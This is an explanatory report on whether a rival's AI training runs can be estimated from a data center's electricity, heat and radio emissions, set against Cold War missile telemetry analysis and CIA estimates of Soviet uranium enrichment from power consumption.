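# Inferring a Rival's AI Training from Power, Heat and Radio Emissions: The Cold War Telemetry Precedent and Its Limits

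## What is being inferred, and which signals could carry it?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of chips specialized for the arithmetic used in AI. It draws electricity, gives off heat and leaks weak radio signals, and someone outside the fence can in principle measure all three. One country might use such measurements to infer how large an AI model another country is training, and to help police an agreement that limits such training. The United States did something somewhat similar during the Cold War, when it intercepted radio signals from Soviet missiles under test and its analysts used them to work out how the missiles performed.

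The Cold War precedent is telemetry, the measurements that instruments aboard a test vehicle take and radio to the engineers who built it. Telemetry intelligence, or TELINT, means intercepting and interpreting another country's telemetry. Bernard (2016), in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*, a history from the US National Security Agency, lists what analysts hoped to learn, including a missile's range, its accuracy, the weight it could lift and the composition of its fuel. When the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their missiles by treaty, each had to check the other from outside. Their interim agreement of 1972, the product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, forbade deliberate concealment that would impede verification by "national technical means". Bernard thinks the negotiators probably left that phrase vague on purpose. It ordinarily refers to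 the satellites, antennas and other sensors that a state operates without the other side's help. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, applied the phrase to AI and broadened it to include whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. Measuring power, heat and radio leakage fits the older, narrower sense.

### The size of a training run

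An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train it, chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and calculate how to adjust every parameter to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words. A training run is the computation that produces a model this way or substantially improves one. An inference workload is computation that runs a finished model to answer requests, without changing its parameters.

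Training and inference rely on largely the same multiplications on the same chips, but training needs more of them. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, gives the usual approximation. Passing one token (a word or part of a word) forward through a model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass that works out the corrections takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, compared with two for inference. The two differ more in how much the chips must coordinate. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results, so developers like to have them in one place, whereas separate inference requests can go to separate machines. Erben and colleagues conclude that giant clusters are mainly useful for training. That was a better rule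 of thumb in 2024 than it is now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest AI data centers, describes them as places where companies may experiment on, train and deploy models, so a very large site is only weak evidence of training.

Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on fractional numbers. Unlike hours or dollars, total FLOP allows comparison between runs on different chips. It also roughly tracks how good the resulting model is. Models trained with more computation predict text better, and the improvement is regular enough for developers to forecast. Erben and colleagues add that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, and that an outsider can check hardware use without reading anyone's code. The European Union's AI Act therefore sets a compute threshold above which a duty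 applies, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ because the lower figure covers too many older models. The leading companies have since gone well past both figures. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, relays a New York Times count of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

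Anyone who knows the model can get its total from the inside, by multiplying six by the number of parameters by the number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within about 6 percent of a much more detailed count. A foreign analyst has neither number and must come at the total through the hardware:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak rate of each chip (FLOP per second) × fraction of the peak achieved × time (seconds)

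Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for large training runs in 2024, has a peak rate of close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. No run achieves the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 percent of peak, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 30 to 50. If 100,000 H100s run at 40 percent of peak for 90 days, the formula yields 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the analyst will rarely know what share of peak the chips reached or how long the run lasted. Large runs usually last between two and four months. Across those durations and 20 to 60 percent of peak, the estimate ranges from 1.0 to 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a sixfold spread even if the chip count is correct. The number format adds to the uncertainty, since the H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

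A data center's electricity meter also registers work that may not count toward a legal threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the computation that directly shapes the final model's parameters. They would exclude abandoned experiments and the generation of artificial training text, although the AI Act's recitals mention the latter. Even a perfect outside measurement of a data center's work would therefore give only an upper limit on what the site contributed to a regulated run, and the true figure could be much lower.

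### From chips to megawatts

Chips now differ so much that a simple count is a poor measure of computing power, so analysts convert counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center estimates puts the H100's rate at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. H100-equivalents measure how fast a site could compute. Calculating a total in FLOP also requires the running time and the fraction of the peak rate achieved.

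IT power is the electricity that a data center's computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and other overhead. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking. That is 1,275 watts per H100, or about 127 megawatts (MW) for 100,000. By Epoch's rule, switches and management machines outside the servers add another 14 percent, which brings the total to 145 MW. So 100,000 H100s need roughly 130 to 150 MW of IT power. To estimate the whole facility's peak draw, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, which would give roughly 175 to 200 MW here.

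A power figure can refer to the whole data center or only to its AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that facilities with Nvidia's newer GB200 systems draw 2.44 times as much power as their AI chips alone. An analyst who confused the two figures would be wrong by that factor even if the rival hid nothing.

The largest AI site in September 2024 had 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months since that summer. By November 2026 the largest site by IT power was Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW, about as much electricity as a million American homes use. The largest by computing capacity was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW. New Carlisle had only 818,000 H100-equivalents, despite its greater power, because the two companies use different chips. New Carlisle therefore used about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent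 and Colossus 2 about 850, so no single conversion factor turns megawatts into computing capacity.

A regulated run can also require much less power than these giant sites draw. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. By the figures above, their servers would draw about 21 MW, and at 40 percent of peak throughput they would need about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. Individual frontier runs have grown too, but they are still much smaller than the largest sites would allow. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips.

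### Three emissions

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. The chips do no mechanical work, so the energy they use warms the silicon, the wiring and the air or water that cools them. Only a tiny share leaves in other forms, such as light in optical fibers or radio waves. Over any long period, the power drawn and the heat rejected are therefore measurements of almost the same quantity. A verifier who has one can use the other as a cross-check, but gains little new information from it. Electrical demand follows the chips' activity within a fraction of a second, while buildings and cooling water take time to warm and cool, so the heat that reaches the outside is a smoothed record of that activity.

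The remaining emission is electromagnetic leakage. Any conductor carrying a changing current radiates a little, and a data center is full of such conductors. The energy is negligible, so leakage is a poor measure of scale, but it might reveal something about what the chips are doing, because their activity affects the pattern of the currents. A side channel is a physical by-product of computing, such as current or radio leakage, that reveals something about the computation.

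None of the three is telemetry in the missile engineers' sense, which limits the analogy. Soviet engineers transmitted measurements by radio because they needed them, so the intercepted signal contained, in some encoding, the quantities that the designers thought most important. AI engineers also monitor their runs closely, logging how hard each chip is working and how the model's error is falling. Erben and colleagues name utilization logs covering the whole run among the records that a regulator would need. But those logs travel over the operator's own cables, and the emissions that reach the outside are waste that nobody designed to carry information.

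### Who wants to know

One user of such inferences is an intelligence service that wants to judge a rival's progress. Even rough comparisons of computing capacity rest on estimates. In August 2026 Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in the New York Times that Google alone was believed to have four times as many AI chips as all of China's companies combined. They wrote that the industry's lack of transparency made computing capacity hard to measure, and they relied on Epoch AI and similar groups for their own figures. An intelligence service can accept a wide margin of error if the estimate is the best it can get, and it can revise the estimate next month.

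The other customer is a verifier, who checks a data center from outside or under an agreement. The party that runs the data center is the operator. Wasil and colleagues name two violations that a verifier would look for, an unauthorized data center and an unauthorized training run, such as one above an agreed number of FLOP. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain why an agreement would limit compute. They would prefer agreements to restrict dangerous AI directly, but AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that, and the size of a run can stand in for its risk. A verifier has a harder job than an intelligence service because it must say whether the operator crossed a line, a false accusation could wreck the agreement, and the operator may be a state with both the means and the motive to mislead.

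The two papers could both be right about electricity, since one addresses how much a data center computed and the other addresses what it computed. Wasil and colleagues think a reasonably accurate measurement of the energy reaching a data center should give a reasonable estimate of the FLOP done there, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Scher and Thiergart think classifying what chips are doing by their power consumption is likely to be difficult against a well-resourced state.

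### Five inferences

Getting from an emission to a judgment about a rival's AI takes five inferences, each of which needs the ones before it:

1. A facility exists at a certain place, and it is an AI data center.
2. It has a certain computing capacity, in H100-equivalents.
3. It did a certain amount of computation over some period, in FLOP.
4. That computation was a training run, and not an inference workload or a crowd of small experiments.
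5. The model that came out of it has certain abilities.

Estimating a site's computing capacity, an early step in the chain, does not establish how the site is used. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, 23 times a month. An analyst who knew that capacity exactly would still not know whether the site had spent the month on one large run, 23 smaller ones, or answering customers' questions.

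An error at one link carries into the next in a way that depends on the link. Errors in capacity and in the amount of computation multiply. Epoch estimates that four out of five of its figures for IT power, which it derives largely from satellite images and public documents, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Applying that margin to the hypothetical run on 100,000 H100s widens the sixfold range to nearly twelvefold, from about 0.7 to 8.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The extremes are unlikely because the errors would all have to point the same way, but a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP falls inside the range, so the verifier could not be certain that the run had crossed it.

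Mistakes about whether a facility exists, or whether its work was training, wrongly omit or include all of the compute involved. An undetected data center adds nothing to the estimate, however good the methods for the rest of the chain. If the verifier mistakes a busy inference workload for a training run, every FLOP of it counts toward a violation that never happened.

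## How did analysts turn intercepted Soviet telemetry into missile performance?

Missile analysts also worked through a chain of inferences, trying to get from a faint radio signal to the weight, thrust and range of a rocket they had never examined. David Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis*, written in the 1960s for readers with security clearances and released by the CIA in 1994, is the clearest public account of how they did it. Brandwein knew the work firsthand. Bernard (2004), in *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story*, names him among the experts whom the US Air Force called together in 1959 to compare conclusions about Soviet missiles.

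### Matching lines to instruments

A missile under test carries instruments throughout its engines and tanks. Each instrument turns a pressure, temperature or flow rate into an electrical signal, and a transmitter radios the readings to the ground on separate channels. In Brandwein's day, each channel usually became a line on a long strip of paper. Soviet engineers had a key matching each line to its instrument, and calibrations for converting the line's height into a pressure or temperature. American analysts had only the lines, and usually just for the part of the flight when the missile was above the listening station's horizon.

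An American station first recorded Soviet missile telemetry on June 20, 1956. That signal had 16 channels, and a second type, recorded a month later, had 48. An NSA researcher quoted by Bernard described the raw data as "noisy, degraded, incomplete, and imperfectly instrumented".

To identify the lines, analysts began with the measurements any rocket engineer would want. Every test would measure the missile's acceleration and the pressure in the chamber where the propellants burn. If pumps fed liquid propellants to the engine, the telemetry would probably also include the pressures at the pumps' inlets and outlets and the speed of the turbine that drove the pumps. American missiles carried the same kinds of instruments, so analysts knew roughly what each line should look like.

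They then checked each guess against physics. Suppose that an engine pushes with constant thrust and burns propellant at a constant rate. The missile gets lighter every second, so its acceleration rises, slowly at first and then steeply. Brandwein gives the equation of the curve, a hyperbola:

a (K1 − t) = K2

Here a is acceleration, t is the time since ignition, and K1 and K2 are constants. The equation is Newton's second law for an object that loses weight steadily. K1 is the weight at ignition divided by the weight of propellant burned each second, or the time the missile would take to burn away if it were all propellant. K2 is the specific impulse, which is the thrust divided by the same burning rate. It measures how much push an engine gets from its propellant.

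A trace with this shape was probably the acceleration, and analysts could use it to find the chamber pressure. Thrust is proportional to chamber pressure, so any small unevenness in thrust appears in both traces at the same moments. The pressure trace, however, does not climb as the missile gets lighter. A trace that had the same small bumps as the acceleration but lacked the hyperbola was therefore a good candidate for chamber pressure.

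Engine shutdown helped analysts identify many of the remaining measurements. The pressures in the pipes and pumps fall to zero in much less than a second, but the heavy turbine takes four to eight seconds to coast to a stop. Brandwein therefore thought it especially important for a recording to include a shutdown or some other big transition. With a fair sample of powered flight, he wrote, an analyst could usually tell whether the missile burned liquid or solid fuel and how many stages it had. Identifying even a few measurements let analysts compare the flight with earlier ones and judge whether the missile was new.

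### Reading the acceleration curve

Brandwein considered acceleration the most useful measurement, and he showed why with a two-stage missile. The first stage shuts down 100 seconds into the flight, the missile coasts for five seconds, and the second stage then burns until 250 seconds. Acceleration stays at a low, steady level for the next ten seconds while small steering engines, called verniers, adjust the final speed. The missile weighs almost the same just before and just after the main engine stops, so the ratio of this low acceleration to the peak before it gives the verniers' share of the total thrust. At 270 seconds, acceleration briefly drops below zero as retrorockets pull the empty rocket away from its payload.

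Analysts can work out the weights by extending the acceleration curve, a hyperbola, past burnout. If the second stage had kept burning and the missile had kept losing weight at the same rate, its weight would eventually have reached zero and its acceleration infinity. The extended curve puts that moment at 308 seconds. Finding it requires only a comparison of heights on the trace, so the analyst doesn't need to know the units. The heights are measured from the accelerometer's near-zero reading during the coast, when no engine is pushing. For the curve to reach infinity at 308 seconds, the trace must be 3.5 times as high above that baseline at burnout as at ignition.

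Because the stage burned propellant at a steady rate, time can stand in for weight. The stage used up its propellant in 145 seconds. At the same rate, whatever remained at burnout would have lasted another 58 seconds. So:

weight at burnout ÷ weight of propellant burned = (308 − 250) ÷ (250 − 105) = 58 ÷ 145 = 0.40

The weight at burnout includes the payload and the empty stage, so the payload must weigh less than 0.40 times as much as the propellant. An analyst could establish this limit without any calibrated instruments, but estimating the payload's weight required an actual weight from another source. In an invented example, if the stage burned 20 tonnes of propellant, 8 tonnes remained at burnout. If the empty tanks and engine weighed 2 tonnes, the payload weighed 6 tonnes. The analyst could then repeat the calculation for the first stage, treating the whole second stage as its payload.

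The result depends on how well the analyst extends the curve. Moving the end point from 308 to 313 seconds raises the burnout weight from 8 tonnes to 8.7. The empty stage has not changed, so the analyst assigns the extra 0.7 tonnes to the payload, and a five-second mistake makes the warhead look more than a tenth heavier.

### From ratios to tonnes and meters

Telemetry directly provided mostly ratios of this kind. Brandwein reported only two notable successes in calibrating Soviet instruments, with accelerometers and with sensors that measured liquid levels in the tanks.

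The simpler way to calibrate an accelerometer was to use a reading from before liftoff. An accelerometer on the launch pad registers one g, the ordinary pull of gravity, so a trace five times as high later in the flight meant the missile was accelerating at five g. But the pad was always below the horizon of the American stations, which could pick up a missile's signal from there only when unusual atmospheric conditions carried it along the Earth's surface. Otherwise analysts had to reconstruct the whole powered flight, usually with a computer, from such things as the probable launch site, the burnout speed and position, and the air's drag on the missile.

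A calibrated accelerometer gave both constants in the equation. In Brandwein's example, K1 is 203 seconds for the second stage, counting from its ignition. If burnout came at five g, K2 would be 5 × 58, or 290 seconds. K2 also helped analysts identify the propellants, because specific impulse depends mainly on the energy in them. The liquid-level sensors narrowed the choice further. If the level fell twice as fast in one of two equally wide tanks, the engine was burning the liquids in a 2 to 1 ratio by volume. Liquid oxygen burns efficiently with the common fuels at ratios below 1.6 to 1, so a ratio of 2 to 1 pointed to nitric acid.

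Analysts did not at first know how large a drop in liquid the level sensors' readings represented. They calibrated one type, which produced a trace with a series of humps as the liquid fell, only after learning the length of one missile's tank by an independent method. If a cycle of eight humps took a tenth of the burning time, it represented a tenth of that tank's length. Analysts could then use the humps to measure the tanks of any other Soviet missile with the same instrument.

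Tank diameter came from sloshing. The level traces sometimes showed a slow ripple, caused by waves on the surface of the liquid. The frequency of the waves depends on the missile's acceleration, the tank's diameter and the shape of its bottom, and the bottom stops mattering once the liquid is more than a tank's width deep. For a deep round tank the standard formula is

D = 3.68 a ÷ (2πf)²

where D is the diameter, a the acceleration and f the number of waves per second. At two g, a ripple with a frequency of 0.78 per second means a tank about three meters across.

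Several other methods relied on comparison with American rockets. The pipe that carries propellant from the upper tank past the lower one vibrates like an organ pipe, at a lower frequency the longer it is, so the frequency indicates the pipe's length, which is nearly that of the lower tank. Chamber pressure also takes longer to die away at shutdown in a larger engine. Brandwein found this second method imprecise, but good enough to distinguish an engine the size of the Saturn's from one the size of the Titan's. He had hoped to learn more from the vibration of the whole missile, but that method had yielded very little because a real missile is too complicated to treat as a hollow tube.

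The tank's dimensions give its volume, and the identity of the propellant gives the density, so the analyst can calculate the propellant's weight. Dividing that weight by the burn time gives the burn rate. Twenty tonnes in 145 seconds is 138 kilograms per second. Multiplying the propellant weight by K1 gives a starting weight of 28 tonnes, and multiplying the burn rate by K2 gives a thrust of 40 tonnes. Analysts had wanted the starting weight and thrust from the beginning, and they calculated both without seeing a drawing of the missile.

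### Getting the signal

At the frequencies used for telemetry, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hid the early part of a flight from distant stations. A missile 1,000 kilometers from a station on level ground comes into view only when it is nearly 80 kilometers up, or somewhat lower allowing for the atmosphere's bending of radio waves. Its first stage may already have burned out by then. The United States therefore put receivers at both ends of the Soviet test ranges and carried some of them on ships or aircraft.

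The earliest useful stations were in Turkey. The CIA added one in Iran in 1958, at a hunting palace belonging to the Shah. Its second Iranian station, which opened in 1964, was much closer than any other American site to Tyuratam, the main Soviet range for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), according to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*. The two Iranian stations were code-named TACKSMAN.

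At the other end of the range, missiles came down on the Kamchatka peninsula in the Soviet Far East, within reach of Shemya, a small American island in the Aleutians. An Army sergeant named Clampett improvised the first receiving station there in an unused building, and in January 1958 it recorded the first telemetry from an ICBM reentering the atmosphere. In 1967 the NSA installed a much more capable system, HARDBALL, at its ANDERS station on the island. Typically, four large horn antennas under a dome on the roof picked up the signal, which the equipment could also use to track the missile. Operators checked the signal on oscilloscopes and recorded it on magnetic tape. According to Bernard, a center in Washington then processed the tapes, and other centers worked out what each instrument had measured and estimated the missile's performance.

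Ships covered the tests that ended in the open Pacific. According to a veteran's account from the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association, when a warning reached the USS McMorris, a small warship, the crew had 15 to 20 minutes to move toward the expected impact point and prepare their receivers. A tape lasted only about 15 minutes, so if they started recording too soon, they might have to change it during the re-entry. Aircraft flew from Shemya for the same purpose. Altitude also let receivers pick up signals that the horizon would have blocked at ground level. In 1959, a U-2 spy plane flying along the Soviet-Iranian border recorded telemetry from the first stage of an ICBM in flight.

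The warnings came largely from intercepted communications. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) describes how listeners in 1957 noticed practice countdowns at Tyuratam, transport flights to and from the base, and radio traffic between the launch site and Kamchatka. *The Defense Special Missile and Astronautics Center* (Bernard) gives April 1964 as the date when the Defense Department set up a joint center of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to spread such warnings. The center, known as DEFSMAC, alerted the ships, aircraft and ground stations and issued the first reports on each launch.

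Satellites could eventually pick up telemetry that the horizon had blocked. The first telemetry satellites, launched from 1963, flew in low orbits that gave them little time over the test ranges, and they picked up so many other signals that the telemetry was hard to isolate. The CIA's later RHYOLITE satellites flew much higher and could listen nearly all the time, even while a missile was still on its pad. That made the one-g reading much easier to get than in Brandwein's day, when getting one was a rare piece of luck.

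Ground stations depended on the consent of their host countries. Pakistan did not renew the lease on the station at Peshawar, which closed by 1970, and Turkey suspended operations for three years from 1975. In 1979 the Iranian revolution closed both TACKSMAN sites, which had supplied some of the best data, while the United States and the Soviet Union were finishing a second treaty to limit their missiles. The Press (1979) relayed reports that the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, expected it to take five years to make up for the loss. In NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. spy eyes blinkered by loss of Iran posts*, Turner confirmed that it had impaired the country's ability to detect cheating, and the administration planned to fly improved U-2s over friendly territory as a partial replacement. But Senator John Glenn, whose colleagues looked to him on verification, believed the United States could no longer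 monitor Soviet missile tests well enough, according to Time's *Spies in the Sky*.

### Where the estimates went wrong

Brandwein ended his article by warning that one successful identification leads to another, but a mistaken one spreads its error through everything that follows. For example, the tank diameter estimated from sloshing varies with the inverse square of the frequency, so if an analyst reads the frequency 5 percent too low, the tank comes out 11 percent too wide. If the analyst knows only the ratio of the tank's length to its width, the estimated volume comes out 36 percent too large, and the estimates of propellant weight and thrust rise with it.

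The best-documented misjudgment concerns accuracy, which is harder to infer than thrust or weight because no instrument aboard a missile measures how far its warhead will miss. Analysts had to estimate that distance from the guidance system and the way the missile flew, without necessarily knowing exactly where the crew was aiming. The CIA prepared an early *National Intelligence Estimate* on the first Soviet ICBM with input from the other intelligence agencies. The estimate described the data on accuracy as "far from exact" and acknowledged relying considerably on analogy with American missiles.

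The SS-19 was a Soviet ICBM with six independently targeted warheads. Analysts measured its accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads would land. In the mid-1970s American intelligence put this radius at about 470 meters for the new Soviet missiles, and expected the next generation to reach 280 meters in the early 1980s. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the SS-19 and two other missiles. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, argues that American analysts apparently mistook these for the next generation, arriving early. They therefore estimated a radius of 220 to 280 meters. If Podvig is right, the analysts made the kind of mistake Brandwein had warned about, misjudging the missiles' performance because they had misidentified them.

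In 1985, the CIA raised its estimate of the SS-19's error radius by "better than a third", to around 400 meters, according to Gordon's *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19*. Podvig cites a history that gives a larger change, from about 220 meters to 390. Podvig also found support for the new estimate in the papers of a former Communist Party adviser on the defense industry, where Soviet documents put the improved SS-19 at 350 to 430 meters. The Soviet test flights behind such figures covered only 6,300 kilometers, but American missile bases were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers away, so the missile may have been even less accurate in a war.

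An error of 100 or 200 meters mattered because the targets were American missiles in hardened underground silos. By a common rule of thumb, a warhead's power to destroy a silo falls with the square of the miss distance. The 1985 revision therefore cut the SS-19's estimated power to between a third and a little over half of its earlier value. By then the old estimate had influenced policy for eight years. It supported the belief that a Soviet first strike could soon destroy most American land-based missiles, and the Carter administration changed its approach to the arms talks partly because of it. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force could barely do what American intelligence had thought it could do a decade earlier.

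More interception might not have settled the matter. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept to the old estimate and recorded its dissent in a footnote. The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) reported that the agencies generally worked from the same observations of missile tests but interpreted them differently. Still, estimates were less accurate where there was no telemetry at all, as with the strength of Soviet silos. American figures ranged from 5,000 to as much as 25,000 pounds per square inch, but the strongest silos in Podvig's documents could withstand 1,500. Even the lowest American figure was more than three times too high, a much larger error than the one about the SS-19.

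### Why it worked as well as it did

The method depended above all on the Soviet engineers' need to broadcast their measurements over long distances, which let anyone with a good antenna in the right place record them. To limit what outsiders learned, the engineers could encrypt the signal, and *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* reported in 1979 that they were developing recoverable tapes that would avoid the need to transmit. But they still needed the measurements and had few convenient ways to get them from a missile.

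Analysts also knew the physics. The acceleration of any rocket that burns propellant steadily follows the same hyperbola, whatever its designer intended. Where analysts used American missiles as a guide, as with the organ-pipe vibration, they assumed that Soviet engineers had solved the same problem in a similar way. An analyst who converts a data center's megawatts into computing capacity has to rely more on assumptions about design, because the answer depends on which chips are inside.

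Analysts benefited from the fact that missile tests were conspicuous and had clear beginnings and ends. A launch took place at a known range, after preparations that intercepted communications often revealed, and analysts could time each stage's ignition and shutdown to the second. The 58 and 145 seconds in Brandwein's example are useful only because the recording shows when the engine started and stopped. A training run has no countdown or impact area, and its building may be busy with other work before and after.

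The Soviets also tested their missiles repeatedly. DEFSMAC recorded 48 Soviet launches of ICBMs and submarine missiles in 1964 and 108 in 1978. A station that missed the first stage on one flight might catch it on the next, and analysts could reuse a calibration from one missile for others that carried the same instrument. The largest AI training runs give analysts far fewer chances, because each takes two to four months and a site that did nothing else could finish at most six in a year.

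Finally, analysts had to check telemetry against other evidence, because no single kind of sensor could answer all their questions. A radar at Diyarbakir in Turkey tracked more than 500 missiles between 1955 and 1964. Its data gave the missiles' trajectories, and therefore their ranges, without anyone having to decode a signal. In the late 1950s, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union had hundreds of ICBMs, telemetry suggested that the program was still in development and moving at a measured pace. Telemetry could not count the missiles on the ground, but The Space Review recounts that satellite photographs eventually showed there were four. Material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, supported the same conclusion.

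## Did Cold War analysts ever estimate secret production from electricity and heat?

While missile analysts were studying telemetry, other American analysts tried to estimate how much uranium and plutonium the Soviet Union was making for nuclear weapons. The plants drew a great deal of electricity, gave off heat and released gases, but they transmitted no measurements that could be intercepted. Physically, the problem was much closer to monitoring a data center than missile telemetry was.

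Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Enrichment plants raise that share to about 90 percent for weapons. The first large Soviet plants did this by gaseous diffusion, repeatedly pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and pass through slightly more easily, so each pass enriches the gas a little. The pumping takes an enormous amount of electricity.

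### A photograph of a control room

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA engineer who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, noticed a picture in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the control room for the power grid of the Urals, the region where some of the most important Soviet nuclear plants stood. As his colleague Henry Lowenhaupt recounts in *The Decryption of a Picture*, a 1967 article for the CIA's classified journal, a board on the wall showed a diagram of the whole grid. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges. Reeves knew of nobody in America or Britain who could read the symbols.

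He started with the one station he could recognize. A long panel in the lower left corner had the same pattern of connections as a hydroelectric station he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had also reported where that station's high-voltage lines went, so he could follow them across the board and name the panels they reached. He took certain dots on the panels to be generators. British engineers had visited two of the region's power plants in 1957 and seen five generators at one and eight at the other. The panels he had matched to those plants had five and eight dots, respectively.

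The rest took about five months. Reeves drew on 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, reports from four visiting delegations and 11 returned prisoners of war, and about 25 local photographs. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of a new line from the Nizhnyaya Tura power plant "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, where the diffusion plant was. A photograph from a reconnaissance balloon showed that the line bypassed the industrial city in between. The power plant evidently existed to supply the diffusion plant and another secret site near Nizhnyaya Tura.

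In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the diffusion plant received 1,000 MW, give or take 15 percent. That was about half what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. It is also almost exactly the IT power of Amazon's New Carlisle data center in 2026. He put the plutonium site at Kyshtym at 150 MW, give or take 30 percent, and the site near Nizhnyaya Tura at up to 100 MW.

A U-2 photographed the area three months later, and analysts concluded from the pictures that the figure for the diffusion plant was only about 10 percent too high. Their check was also an estimate, based on the substations and power lines they could see. Cloud hid Kyshtym, so Reeves's less certain figure for that site went unchecked. When the CIA studied the region's power supply again in 1961, cloud covered the whole stretch between Nizhnyaya Tura and Verkh Neyvinsk in its satellite photographs. The site near Nizhnyaya Tura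 turned out to be where the Soviets made and stored nuclear weapons. Reeves had known roughly how much electricity it used, but not what the site was for.

### From megawatts to uranium

Reeves's figure mattered because, as Lowenhaupt put it, a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it consumes. The calculation is a single division:

enrichment done = electricity supplied ÷ electricity needed per unit of enrichment

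Enrichment is usually measured in separative work units (SWU), which describe how much isotope separation a plant does. Gaseous diffusion needs up to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU (World Nuclear University, 2025). A supply of 1,000 MW provides 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, enough for 2.9 million SWU at that rate. Applying Reeves's 15 percent margin gives a range of 2.5 to 3.4 million SWU.

Evidence that emerged after the Cold War suggests that the plant's output was much lower. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates that its capacity was 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and that upgrades had doubled it by 1962. Even with Reeves's 10 percent error corrected, the division gives about 2.65 million SWU a year, roughly one and a half to three times Podvig's figures. Podvig's totals imply about 210 SWU per kilogram of weapon-grade uranium,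 and he allows 20 kilograms per warhead. At those rates, the division gives enough uranium for about 630 warheads a year, compared with about 210 for a capacity of 0.9 million SWU.

The error most likely came from the assumed efficiency. If Podvig's capacities are right and all the electricity went into enrichment, the plant was using 4,400 to 8,800 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Early Soviet machines may well have been that inefficient. But some of the electricity may have gone to other uses at the site, and Podvig's figures are themselves reconstructions. Reeves's work on the power lines was excellent, but it could not resolve any of these uncertainties.

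American intelligence estimated Soviet production more accurately than the simple division would have. According to NonPro Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), a declassified estimate put total Soviet production at the equivalent of 76 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium-235 by mid-1961. If every Soviet plant grew steadily between the dates in Podvig's history, the plants had produced roughly 13 million SWU by then, enough for a little over 60 tonnes. The American figure was therefore perhaps a fifth too high. The analysts presumably assumed less efficient machines or had other evidence to correct their estimate. Their forecast of 285 tonnes by mid-1966 was less accurate, since the same rough reconstruction gives about 190.

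The Soviet Union also didn't use all its enrichment for bombs. Podvig estimates that it had done about 400 million SWU by the end of 1987, of which 264 million were available for weapon-grade uranium. Most of the rest went into fuel for power stations, submarines and foreign customers. An analyst who knew the exact total but assumed it was all for weapons would have overestimated the supply of bomb material by about 50%.

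### The change to centrifuges

A gas centrifuge separates isotopes by spinning the gas so fast that the heavier molecules gather near the wall. This takes far less electricity than gaseous diffusion, which pumps the gas through barriers. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, reports that switching from diffusion to centrifuges cut the electricity used for Soviet enrichment to about a tenth, while capacity rose two- to threefold. The electricity needed per separative work unit (SWU) therefore fell by a factor of 20 to 30. An analyst who estimated capacity from electricity use alone, assuming diffusion's efficiency, would have concluded that it had fallen by about 90 percent when it had doubled or tripled.

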